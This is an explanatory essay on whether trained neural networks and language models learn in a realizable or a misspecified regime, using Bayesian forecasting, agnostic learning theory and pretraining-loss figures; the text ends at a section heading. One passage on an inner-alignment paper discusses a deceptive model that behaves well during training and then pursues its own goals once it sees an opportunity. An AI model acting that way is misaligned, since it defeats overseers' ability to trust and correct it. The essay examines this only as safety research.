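# Whether trained neural networks operate in a realizable or a misspecified regime

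## What it means for the truth to lie inside or outside a hypothesis class

A learner that forecasts data works from a set of candidate descriptions of the process that generates the data, called its hypothesis class. The learner is in the *realizable* (or "well-specified") regime if the true process is one of the candidates, and in the *misspecified* regime if it is not. In the misspecified regime, more data can lead the learner only to approximations of the truth. The candidates are usually easy to identify for a simple statistical model. It is much less clear which regime describes a trained neural network, which is a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples.

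Whether trained networks are realizable matters because theories of advanced agents tend to prove their guarantees under realizability. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that the true environment is in the class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a more recent theory of agents that learn about one another, makes a similar assumption in its convergence theorem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider the assumption strong in general and even more questionable when the environment contains other agents, since it fails if those agents are as powerful as the learner.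 They also discuss the suggestion that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, will need learners that don't rely on this assumption. The theorems may describe trained networks tolerably well if those networks come close to realizability, but otherwise they don't apply to them.

### Beliefs, forecasts and losses

Write x for the data so far and h for a hypothesis. Each hypothesis assigns a probability P(x | h) to every possible run of data. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is a probability P(h) for each hypothesis before any data arrive, and revises it by Bayes' rule:

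P(h | x) = P(x | h) P(h) / P(x)

Here P(x) is the sum of P(x | g) P(g) over every hypothesis g in the class. The probabilities P(h | x) form the posterior. Because the rule multiplies the prior P(h) by P(x | h) / P(x), a hypothesis with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data.

To forecast the next observation y, the Bayesian doesn't choose a favourite hypothesis. The forecast is an average over all of them, with the posterior probabilities as weights, and its name is the posterior predictive:

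Q(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) P(y | x, h)

If the hypotheses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, write the same forecast as the probability that the whole mixture of hypotheses gives to x followed by y, divided by the probability it gives to x alone. This ratio shows that the Bayesian never needs a separate step to estimate which hypothesis is right.

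Log loss scores such forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability q to what then happened loses −log₂ q bits, so a forecast of one half costs 1 bit, a forecast of one quarter costs 2, and correct certainty costs nothing. Suppose the true source is S. The expected extra loss of forecasting with Q instead of S is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(S ‖ Q) = Σ S(y) log₂ [S(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Regret is a predictor's extra loss compared with a stated reference, and the choice of reference makes a large difference. Feder and Urbanke compare a predictor with the true source. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, compare it with the best hypothesis in the class, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. The misfit of the class is that smallest divergence, in bits per observation,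 and it is zero when the source is realizable.

Misspecification comes in degrees. Suppose a learner considers only coins whose chance of heads is a whole percentage, and the real coin lands heads with probability 0.805. The learner is strictly misspecified, but its 80 per cent coin misses the truth by only about 0.00011 bits per flip. It takes nearly 9,000 flips for the expected evidence in favour of the true value over 80 per cent to reach one bit, or odds of two to one. For anyone with a few hundred flips, the source is approximately realizable, because that much data cannot reveal the misfit.

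For a Bayesian with a countable list of hypotheses, realizability means that the true source has a prior probability above zero, however small. This probability is called the *grain of truth*. The phrase comes from game theory, and Demski and Garrabrant trace it to 1993 work by Kalai and Lehrer. In a game, a player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the strategies that the other players actually use. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) connects this condition to the single-learner case by treating the game and the other players together as one environment.

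Realizability is harder to satisfy in games. Demski and Garrabrant observe that in machine learning one can usually assume realizability without contradiction, even if the assumption is false, whereas in a game the assumption itself may be inconsistent. Kosoy and Pathak explain how this can happen when Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy is in some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, so a player who learns well may violate the opponent's assumption.

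### Laplace's rule on three sequences

A small example shows how differently a misspecified learner can fare. The essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* sets one Bayesian learner to forecast three sequences of coin flips. The learner's hypotheses are coins with a fixed chance θ of heads, each flip independent of the others, and its prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n flips with k heads, the posterior density is proportional to θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Averaging θ over this density gives Laplace's rule of succession:

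forecast of heads = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The effect is as if the learner had seen one head and one tail before the start. (With a continuum of coins, any exact value of θ has prior probability zero, so the countable definition of a grain of truth doesn't carry over directly. What does the work instead is that the prior gives positive probability to every interval around the true value.)

Suppose the source is a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. If the first five flips are head, head, tail, head, head, the forecasts of heads are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 3/5 and 2/3 for those flips, and 5/7 for the sixth. The forecast is 0.794 after 80 heads in 100 flips and 0.799 after 800 in 1,000. The source is in the class, and the forecasts converge to its true probability of heads. Each flip remains uncertain because the coin is random, so even a forecaster who knows the probability exactly loses 0.72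 bits per flip on average.

If the flips strictly alternate, starting with a head, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. No hypothesis in the class lets a flip depend on the one before it, so the forecasts cannot use the pattern. A coin with chance θ of heads loses on average −½ log₂ θ − ½ log₂(1 − θ) bits per flip on this sequence, which reaches its minimum of 1 bit at θ = ½. A forecaster who knew the pattern would lose nothing, so the misfit is 1 bit per flip. Over the first 100 flips, Laplace's rule loses about 103 bits. Whether it has done well depends on the comparison, since its regret is about 3 bits against the best coin and 103 bits against the truth.

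The last sequence comes in blocks that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. These are the forecasts at the start of each block.

| Flips so far | Heads so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 head |
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2/3 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 6/17 ≈ 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 2/3 | 32 tails |
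| 63 | 21 | 22/65 ≈ 0.34 | 64 heads |

From the second block on, every block begins with the forecast on the wrong side of one half. In the longer blocks, it stays there for roughly the first third of the flips, and because the blocks keep doubling in length, each stretch of wrong forecasts is about twice as long as the last. More data don't help, because the proportion of heads never settles. The best-fitting coin's probability of heads keeps moving between about one third and two thirds, so the learner has no single coin to converge on.

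This problem is not visible in the posterior. After 127 flips the posterior has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.04, which looks fairly precise. After the next block of 128 tails the mean is 0.33, eight of those standard deviations away. The problem is hardly visible in the score either. Over the first 127 flips Laplace's rule loses about 120 bits in total, slightly less than the 127 bits lost by always forecasting one half. So a misspecified learner can have a respectable loss and a narrow posterior even though its forecasts lean the wrong way each time a new block starts.

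### Realizable and agnostic learning

Much of learning theory uses no prior but makes the same distinction under another name. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) presents the standard set-up for classification, in which inputs come from a fixed distribution, an unknown rule c labels each input, and the learner has to produce a rule h from the class. The risk R(h) is the probability that h and c disagree on a new input. Learning is realizable when the class contains a rule with zero risk, and the learner must then find, with high probability, a rule whose risk is below some small ε.

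Agnostic learning drops the assumption. The learner must now find a rule with

R(h) ≤ (lowest risk in the class) + ε

and the lowest risk in the class may be anything. The name goes back to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, who explain in *Toward efficient agnostic learning* (1992) that the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple or succinct explanation. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, carry the idea over to probabilistic forecasts, and list "agnostic learning" and "model mismatch" among the names for the misspecified problem.

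A learner needs more data when it can't assume that the truth lies in its hypothesis class. Kandasamy, Thampakkul and Pence (2024) give bounds for both cases in their lecture notes, *PAC Learning and ERM*. For a learner with 1,000 candidate rules, a tolerance of one percentage point and a 95 per cent chance of success, about 990 examples are enough in the realizable case and about 212,000 in the agnostic case.

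The two vocabularies don't match perfectly. In classification, realizability usually rules out noise, as Kandasamy and colleagues remark, because no fixed rule can get random labels right every time. In probabilistic forecasting, the class only has to contain the right probabilities, so noise is allowed. The 80 per cent coin above is a realizable source for Laplace's rule, even though anyone who has to predict heads or tails will be wrong at least a fifth of the time. This more lenient standard applies to neural networks that output probabilities, as language models do.

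Diochnos also points out that a rule can have zero risk under a fixed input distribution and still differ from the true rule on inputs that never occur. Diochnos therefore uses a stricter definition, which requires the class to contain the true rule itself. The looser definition, which requires only a rule with zero risk, is enough if the learner sees only the kind of inputs it trained on, but it gives no guarantee if the inputs change.

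### Neural networks as learners

Training a neural network starts from random weights. A computer then repeatedly runs the network on some training examples, measures the loss, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, and makes those changes. For a language model, the examples are text, the forecast is a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the loss is the log loss defined above. Nobody writes down a prior or a list of hypotheses.

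A trained network can also learn from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, if a prompt gives a language model several English words with their translations into an invented code, then one more English word, the model can often translate that word too.

In-context learning can come very close to Bayesian prediction. Feder and Urbanke trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence had its own chance of heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A Bayesian who knows only this would forecast using Laplace's rule, and the transformer's forecasts on new sequences followed that rule closely for every coin they tested and at every point in the sequence. They trained another network only on coins with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads, and its forecasts followed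 those of a Bayesian who considers just those two coins. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at 11/12, about 0.92, while the Bayesian with two coins puts it at 0.80. Both networks acquired their hypothesis classes from the sequences they trained on, with no list of coins built in.

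## Which hypotheses and which truth the question is about

Feder and Urbanke's coin-flip experiment has two learners. The first is the training procedure, which used many sequences to find a set of weights. The second is the trained network, which saw some flips of a new coin and predicted the next one with its weights fixed. Each learner has its own hypotheses and its own true source, so the answer to whether "the network" is realizable can differ between them.

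### Weights and context

At the level of weights, each setting w is a hypothesis that assigns a probability P(y | x, w) to every output y given every input x. The hypothesis class is the set of distributions these settings produce. The true source is the process that generated the training data, and training does the inference. Many settings produce the same distribution. This redundancy affects learning, as singular learning theory studies, but not whether the class contains the true source.

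At the level of context, the hypotheses are the tasks in the training family, meaning the sources that generated the training sequences. The frequencies of these tasks act as the prior. The true source is whatever generated the current prompt. Inference happens in the forward pass, the single run of the network that turns a prompt into a forecast.

Take the network that trained only on coins with a 20 or an 80 per cent chance of heads. If a prompt contains d more heads than tails, the odds in favour of the 80 per cent coin are 4ᵈ to 1, and the posterior predictive is

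forecast of heads = 0.2 + 0.6 × 4ᵈ / (1 + 4ᵈ)

The formula gives 0.5 for d = 0, 0.68 for d = 1 and 0.79 for d = 3. A network that computes it forecasts its training data as well as possible, so it is realizable at the level of weights. If the same network is given flips of a fair coin, it is misspecified at the level of context, because neither of its two coins is fair. Predicting with either coin loses 1.32 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the truth, so the misfit is 0.32 bits per flip.

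The reverse can also happen. Suppose a network trains on coins of every bias but receives only the last three flips as input. Every coin is in the training family, so the hypotheses at the level of context include the true one, but no setting of the weights can make use of earlier flips. The best available forecast is Laplace's rule on those three, (k + 1)/5 for k heads, and for an 80 per cent coin it keeps moving among 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Averaged over all coins, this network loses about 0.85 bits per flip, while a Bayesian predictor with a long memory approaches about 0.72.

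For a language model, the true source at the level of weights is the distribution of text in its training corpus. At the level of context, the true source may be the author of a particular email or a user who writes in an invented code.

### What a network can express and what training can reach

A trained network can also fall short of the truth when its class contains the truth. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, separates the causes by splitting the excess risk. Write f̂ for the trained network, f* for the ideal predictor and R_min for the lowest risk in the class (strictly, the greatest lower bound):

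R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − R_min] + [R_min − R(f*)]

If the risk is expected log loss and f* is the true source, the last bracket is the misfit. The bracket before it is the shortfall of training, which is positive if the learner had too little data to identify the best network or if the training algorithm failed to find it. Under realizability the misfit is zero, but the shortfall can still be positive.

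Parity is a standard example of a target that a network can express but can hardly learn through training. Suppose each input is a string of 50 random bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. A small network can compute this label exactly. But there are about 10¹⁵ possible subsets, and at a random start the gradient of the loss is almost the same whichever subset is correct, so it provides almost no information about which one to learn.

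In practice, a hypothesis that training never reaches might as well have zero prior probability. It therefore matters whether "hypotheses" means all the distributions an architecture can express or the usually much smaller set that training can find with a given amount of data and computation. A proof that the architecture can express the true distribution doesn't show that training can find it.

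### Universal approximation and exact fit

People sometimes infer realizability from the universal approximation theorem, because it seems to imply that neural networks can represent anything and that the truth is therefore always in the class. In Zhao's version, for any continuous target function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance ε, some network with a single hidden layer stays within ε of the target everywhere in the region, provided that its units apply a continuous function that isn't a polynomial.

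However, the necessary width depends on the target and on ε. The theorem covers networks of all widths taken together, while anyone who trains a network has chosen one width. Consider the curve y = x² between 0 and 1. Networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, can only compute functions made of straight pieces. With m equal pieces, such a function can match the curve to within 1/(8m²), or 0.00125 for ten pieces. More pieces reduce the error, but no finite number of them brings it to zero.

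The required width can also be impractically large. A simple construction in Zhao's book divides a d-dimensional cube into small cells and stores one value for each. Reaching error ε takes about (ρ/ε)ᵈ cells, where ρ limits how steeply the target can change. For ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 cells in one dimension and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. Zhao attributes this growth to the target rather than to an inefficient proof, because a function with no structure beyond continuity can behave differently in every cell.

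Targets with more structure can be approximated with fewer hidden units. Barron's theorem, from 1993, covers functions with little high-frequency oscillation and guarantees a mean squared error of at most C·B²/k for a network with k hidden units. Here B measures how much of the function's spectrum lies at high frequencies, and C is a constant that depends on the domain and the conventions. For a single wave, a tenfold increase in frequency multiplies B by ten, so the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many units. A network of a given size may therefore have a small misfit for one target and a large one for another, a difference that doesn't appear in a theorem about unlimited width.

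A network's ability to fit its training set exactly also does not establish that its hypothesis class contains the truth. An overparameterized network can do this in many different ways, and large image classifiers can do it even when all the labels are random.

Random labels show why an exact fit to the training data doesn't imply that the hypothesis class contains the true distribution. With ten classes and labels drawn uniformly at random, the true conditional distribution gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image. Suppose a network has memorized the training labels, giving each a probability of 0.99 and spreading the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Its training loss is about 0.014 bits per image. On fresh random labels for the same images, its average loss is about 8.8 bits per image, compared with 3.3 for the true distribution. The hypothesis class does contain the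 true distribution here, since a network whose last layer has only zero weights gives every class a probability of 0.1. But we can't infer this from the exact fit, and training for an exact fit moves the network's predictions away from the true distribution.

A class of models can fit the training data exactly without containing the truth. For any 100 points on a sine curve, some polynomial of degree at most 99 passes through all of them, but no polynomial is a sine curve. An exact fit establishes only that the class contains a rule that reproduces the training examples. If the true source were those same examples, sampled repeatedly, the problem would be realizable, but the goal is usually to predict something else. Networks that agree on the training examples may disagree elsewhere, a problem called underspecification.

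### A world larger than the learner

There is also an argument that no learner in the real world can be realizable. Vanessa Kosoy explains it on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, and *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* calls the underlying limitation "irreflexivity". Its premises are roughly these:

- A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so none of them can take more computation than the learner can perform.
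- The world contains the learner and a great deal besides, so computing what the world does takes more than the learner can perform.
- A hypothesis is true only if it describes the world exactly.

If all of this holds, the true hypothesis is never in the class. Kosoy describes this as a "dogmatic belief", in which a Bayesian gives probability one to the false claim that the world has low computational complexity, because every hypothesis in the prior has low complexity.

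Self-reference can also make an accurate model impossible. In *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong, so no map can be accurate, however much computing power the mapmaker has. The same problem arises when an agent hears a prediction of its own action and does the opposite.

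Self-reference alone doesn't rule out realizability, though. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes idealized agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they are learning about, consider every computable universe, and still have a grain of truth. They rely on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant observe that agents built on such oracles need unlimited processing power. So for real machines, the argument against realizability depends more on limited computation than on the paradoxes of self-reference.

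*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing a paper on imitation learning, argues briefly that a learner doesn't have to model itself. As long as the barrier between the computer and the outside world holds, a model of only the outside world makes the same predictions as a model of the whole world, and can equally be considered the true one. But the outside world still contains other computers and people, some of which may be as hard to compute as the learner.

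When the learner is a network that predicts text, the weakest premise seems to be that it must describe the world exactly. The true distribution is over text, and most of what happens in the universe has no effect on the next word. Text can still be too hard to compute. For example, each line of a log file might give a very large number and then its two prime factors. To predict the factors, the network would have to factorize the number in a forward pass, and nobody knows how to factorize large enough numbers quickly on an ordinary computer. If the factors came first, the network would only have to multiply them. Lines that are too hard to compute make the network misspecified in the strict sense, though they may be very rare.

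Demski and Garrabrant point out that a small agent might have the correct laws of physics and starting conditions, yet be able to work out their consequences only roughly. It isn't obvious whether such an agent has the truth among its hypotheses. In the Bayesian sense it doesn't, because a Bayesian hypothesis includes all its consequences. A neural network in this position doesn't either, if its hypotheses are the forecasts it computes. By that definition, a network that encodes the definition of a prime factor but can't find the factors is still misspecified on the log file.

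### Learning without simulating

A commenter under *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* asks when a learner needs to simulate the truth exactly. Suppose an unknown function on graphs (sets of points, some of them joined by lines) is one of two candidates. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the second gives the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very hard to compute for large graphs. But a learner that can choose the graphs can ask for the function's value on one in which all n points are joined to one another. The answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second, so the learner can identify the true function with one question even though it can't simulate it.

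Another commenter replied that this is correct but mostly irrelevant. Outside contrived examples, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate. It is also hard to believe that anyone could write down a feasibly learnable class that contains an exact description of the universe.

The example also helps a forecaster less than it helps someone who only wants to name the function. After the question about the fully joined graph, the learner knows which function it is but still can't forecast the label of the next large graph. Networks are trained to forecast, so the limit on computation applies to them even where the truth is easy to identify. But the reply again depends on the learner needing an exact description of the universe, and a forecaster of text doesn't need one.

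### What a misspecified Bayesian keeps

Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to think that misspecification needn't be a disaster for forecasts. For any hypothesis h, the Bayesian mixture gives the data x a probability of at least P(h) P(x | h), because that product is one of the terms in the sum. Taking logarithms gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + log₂ [1 / P(h)]

For a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1/1,024, the extra loss is at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence. The derivation doesn't refer to the true source, so the bound holds in both the realizable and misspecified regimes. Demski and Garrabrant therefore resist describing AIXI as an agent that assumes the world is computable. Its forecasts are nearly as good as those of any computable forecaster, whether or not the world is computable.

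They also list failures that the bound doesn't rule out. The posterior can swing forever between hypotheses, much as the predictions of Laplace's rule kept swinging on the doubling blocks. Stated probabilities may not match frequencies, and estimates of averages, hidden variables or causes can be badly wrong.

Good performance on every hypothesis in a class does not guarantee good decisions outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* constructs an agent whose hypotheses are all "bandits", environments in which each observation depends only on the action just taken. One of the agent's two actions is always worse. The agent takes that action as long as the observations strictly alternate, and switches permanently to the other when the pattern breaks. If each observation is like a fair coin flip, the pattern lasts two steps on average, and no bandit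 makes it last much longer, so the agent has almost no regret on any hypothesis in its class. But in an environment where the observations always alternate, it takes the worse action forever. The essay calls the example contrived, and it is fair to doubt that training would ever produce such a policy.

The same essay reports a more encouraging theorem about Solomonoff induction, which Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011. Solomonoff induction, the forecasting method behind AIXI, considers every program and gives shorter ones more weight. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence has the same value, it learns to predict those bits, even if the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The whole sequence is outside the hypothesis class in that case, but the learner still learns the part it can describe. The 2011 paper left open whether this also works if the even-numbered bits have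 the same value only most of the time.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Kosoy addresses misspecification by changing what a hypothesis is. In infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, the hypothesis "every second bit is zero" fixes half the sequence and places no constraint on the other half, which may be uncomputable.

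In the AXRP interview, Filan wasn't sure that this helps, because an ordinary Bayesian could average over the distributions in the set and would do well if the truth is inside the set and badly if it is outside. Kosoy replied that any such average gives definite forecasts for the bits that the hypothesis was supposed to leave open. The learner has to compute those forecasts, so it again has to assume that the world is simple. With sets, the truth must still lie inside one of the hypotheses, but this requirement is much weaker if a hypothesis can leave most of the world unspecified.

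*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* questions how much weaker the infra-Bayesian realizability assumption is in practice than the classical one. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case that its hypotheses allow. In the essay's example, an agent learns that hot stoves burn and then has more good luck than any of its hypotheses can explain. Its guarantees no longer apply, and it may as well touch the stove. To prevent this, the hypotheses would probably have to describe the world in a lot of detail, which is close to the original problem. The author still sees some improvement over the classical theory, which seems reasonable.

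Ordinary networks are still in the same situation as Kosoy's Bayesian. A language model, for example, outputs a single probability for each possible next token, including tokens it has no good way to predict.

### Realizability or the gap between networks and Bayes

A trained network may violate a theorem's assumptions in other ways, for instance by not being Bayesian. Commenters under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* disagreed about which violation is worse. The paper's learner imitates a human demonstrator by keeping several plausible models of the demonstrator and asking for help when their predictions differ. This should limit the harm from a model with its own goals that behaves well only until it sees an opportunity. The proof assumes that the true model of the demonstrator has positive prior probability.

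One commenter thought this assumption was the main weakness, and that the difference between deep learning and Bayesian inference mattered less. The commenter had proposed training a model on environments drawn from the learner's prior. If the real environment is realizable, it is in effect one more draw from that prior, so a deceptive model can't tell when training has ended. A sceptic objected that realizability only gives the true model some prior probability. Training would still select a deceptive model that had a higher prior probability and behaved the same way during training, at least if training is more like picking the single most probable hypothesis than like averaging over all of them. The commenter replied that Bayesian guarantees scale with the prior probability of the true environment, which is why that environment can be treated as a draw from the prior. The sceptic then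 agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability in this sense, and doubted that the assumption would be useful in practice.

The two ended up closer to agreement than they began, but the sceptic's point about picking one hypothesis deserves more weight than it got. One of the paper's authors noted elsewhere in the comments that a full Bayesian's errors grow with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the prior probability of the truth, while the errors of a learner that follows only the most probable hypothesis can grow with 1/P. For P = 2⁻²⁰, those figures are about twenty and about a million. A network could therefore learn very slowly even in the realizable regime if it resembles the second kind of learner.

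The size of P matters as well. Another commenter guessed that the correct model of a human demonstrator would have a prior probability below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. If so, even the logarithmic bound allows 10¹⁴ bits of extra loss, or ten bits per token in a training set of ten trillion tokens. A grain of truth that small satisfies the definition of realizability, but the bound then guarantees nothing observable.

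### How much misfit the data can reveal

Zhao treats realizability as a clean starting point for mathematics and misspecification as the more common case. Strictly speaking, a network trained on human text is almost certainly misspecified, because it is very unlikely that any setting of its weights matches the distribution of that text exactly. It is more useful to ask how large the misfit is and whether the available data can reveal it.

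The coin with a 0.805 chance of heads needed nearly 9,000 flips to show its small misfit. In general, a misfit of e bits per observation gives one bit of expected evidence after 1/e observations, and ten bits, or odds of about a thousand to one, after 10/e. With far fewer than 1/e observations, theorems that assume realizability should describe the learner's forecasts fairly well. (The learner won't necessarily notice when the evidence does arrive. One needs the true source, or something close to it, for comparison, and the learner's class has nothing closer than the hypothesis it is already using.)

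The answer depends on the distribution of inputs as much as on the network. In the earlier example of a log file of numbers and their factors, suppose that one token in a million in the training text is a digit that the network can't compute, so it has to guess among the ten digits, which adds 3.3 bits of loss. Averaged over all the text, the misfit is 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ bits per token, which takes about 300,000 tokens to show. If a user then pastes in a log file where a third of the tokens are such digits, the misfit is about 1.1 bits per token and shows almost at once, even though the network and the rule for factorizing numbers are the same. Zhao makes the same point about approximation in general: a function can have a small average error under the data distribution and behave badly in regions where that distribution puts almost no probability.

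A training corpus contains far more data than a prompt, so it can reveal much smaller misfits. A prompt of 100,000 tokens can't reveal a misfit much below 10⁻⁵ bits per token, whereas ten trillion training tokens could in principle reveal one of 10⁻¹³. Approximate realizability is therefore far easier to satisfy for a task in a prompt than for a training corpus. A language model could easily satisfy it for most of the prompts it sees but fail it by many orders of magnitude for its training text.

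### Pretraining loss as evidence

The best public evidence about misfit on real text comes from pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to forecast a very large corpus. Its expected log loss on new text from the same source has three parts:

loss = entropy of the source + misfit + shortfall of training

The entropy is what a forecaster who knew the true source would lose, so no model can get below it on average.

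*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which is log loss in another form. It covers 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, and OpenAI tested all of them on one fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a more recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to company figures listed in *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, puts the rate of decline at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since then.

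The entropy of the test data is at most 0.76 on this scale, so GPT-3.5 was at least 0.23 above the entropy and GPT-4 at least 0.15 above it. If the figures are losses per token, a handful of tokens is enough to detect GPT-3.5's gap. By the standard of 1/e observations, the earlier models' forecasts were far from those of a learner that had found the true source.

This doesn't show that their hypothesis classes were too small. GPT-3.5 may have been unable to express a better forecaster of code, or its training may have failed to find one it could express, for lack of data, computation or a good enough algorithm. Successive models tend to differ in all of these respects at once, so comparing them doesn't reveal whether the class or the training was the limit. A better test would keep an architecture fixed and give it more data and more training. If its loss kept falling towards that of the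 later models, the class wasn't the obstacle. If it levelled off well above theirs, either the architecture couldn't express anything better or the training method couldn't find it. It is also somewhat unclear which truth the test concerns, because a company's private code isn't a random sample of the text its models trained on, and part of the gap may come from that difference.

OpenAI reports that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, doesn't reduce perplexity. If the main obstacle were too little computation per token, one might have expected the extra steps to help. This is weak evidence against that explanation, since models learn to reason towards answers to questions and not towards the next token in someone else's program.

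The series also doesn't show where the floor is, because nobody knows the entropy of a codebase. Pachocki expects further gains in capability between 0.68 and 0.7, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't think its models have reached the floor. With artificial data, whoever generates the data can calculate the entropy. For long sequences from coins of every bias, it is about 0.72 bits per flip. The network that could see only three flips therefore has an excess loss of about an eighth of a bit, which is known to result from that limit.

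## What each regime predicts

One can calculate how an exact Bayesian's forecasts and beliefs develop in each regime. Trained networks are at most approximately Bayesian, but the calculations show which signs of realizability or misspecification to look for in them.

### Total loss in the realizable regime

The bound on a mixture's loss holds against every hypothesis in the class. In the realizable regime, one of those hypotheses is the true source S, so for the mixture Q the bound becomes

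Q(x) ≥ P(S) S(x), and therefore log₂ [S(x) / Q(x)] ≤ log₂ [1 / P(S)]

The left side of the last inequality is the Bayesian's extra loss on x compared with a forecaster who knew the source. For a sequence, this extra loss is the sum of the extra losses on the individual forecasts. Averaging over the data that S produces gives

Σ (expected KL divergence of the forecast at step t) ≤ log₂ [1 / P(S)]

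If the truth has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the total expected extra loss is at most 20 bits however long the sequence is, so the errors have to die out. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* uses this kind of bound to limit how often a forecast can be far from the truth. For yes-or-no observations, each forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.029 bits, so a total of 20 bits allows fewer than 700 such forecasts on average. If the source is deterministic, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that the probabilities the learner gives to wrong outcomes sum to at most ln [1 / P(S)] over the whole future, or about 14 in this case.

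*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends the guarantee to a trained model that only approximates the Bayesian mixture. The gap between the model and the mixture is the KL divergence from the mixture to the model over whole sequences, which equals the model's expected training loss minus the lowest possible loss. If this gap is finite, the model's total squared error is finite on every source in the class.

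A model with nearly perfect training loss can still approximate the Bayesian predictor poorly on rare sources. A source with prior probability P(S) supplies that share of the training sequences, so a gap of η bits allows the model to diverge from the Bayesian predictor by up to η / P(S) bits on that source. For example, if the gap is 0.01 bits and a source generates one training sequence in a thousand, the divergence on that source can reach 10 bits.

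### Merging of opinions

The bound on total loss concerns one forecast at a time, but a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers the whole future. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives the theorem's condition as absolute continuity, which means that any event with probability zero for the learner also has probability zero under the true source. If this holds, then with probability one the learner's beliefs merge with the truth. The largest difference between the learner's probability and the true probability of any future event shrinks to zero, even for events that involve infinitely many observations. A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition, because Q(x) ≥ P(S) S(x).

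If a learner's prior lacks a grain of truth, meaning it gives the true distribution zero probability, its forecasts of the next observation can still converge to the truth while its beliefs about the infinite future never do. For example, suppose a learner uses Laplace's rule on a coin that always lands heads. After n flips, its forecast probability of another head is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches one. But it still gives probability zero to all future flips landing heads, because its prior on θ, the coin's probability of heads, puts no probability on θ = 1 exactly.

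Now suppose the learner assigns a prior probability of one in a thousand to a coin that always lands heads. After 1,000 heads it gives roughly even odds that heads will continue for ever, and after 100,000 it is 99 per cent confident. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, applies the theorem to the old puzzle of how anyone can come to believe that all ravens are black after seeing finitely many. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

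The theorem covers only what the learner observes. If two hypotheses give the same probability to everything the learner will ever see, their relative odds never change from the prior. For example, an agent that never pulls a certain lever may stay wrong forever about what the lever does, even if its prior contains the truth, its opinions merge in the theorem's sense, and it perfectly forecasts everything it does see.

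### Loss and belief in the misspecified regime

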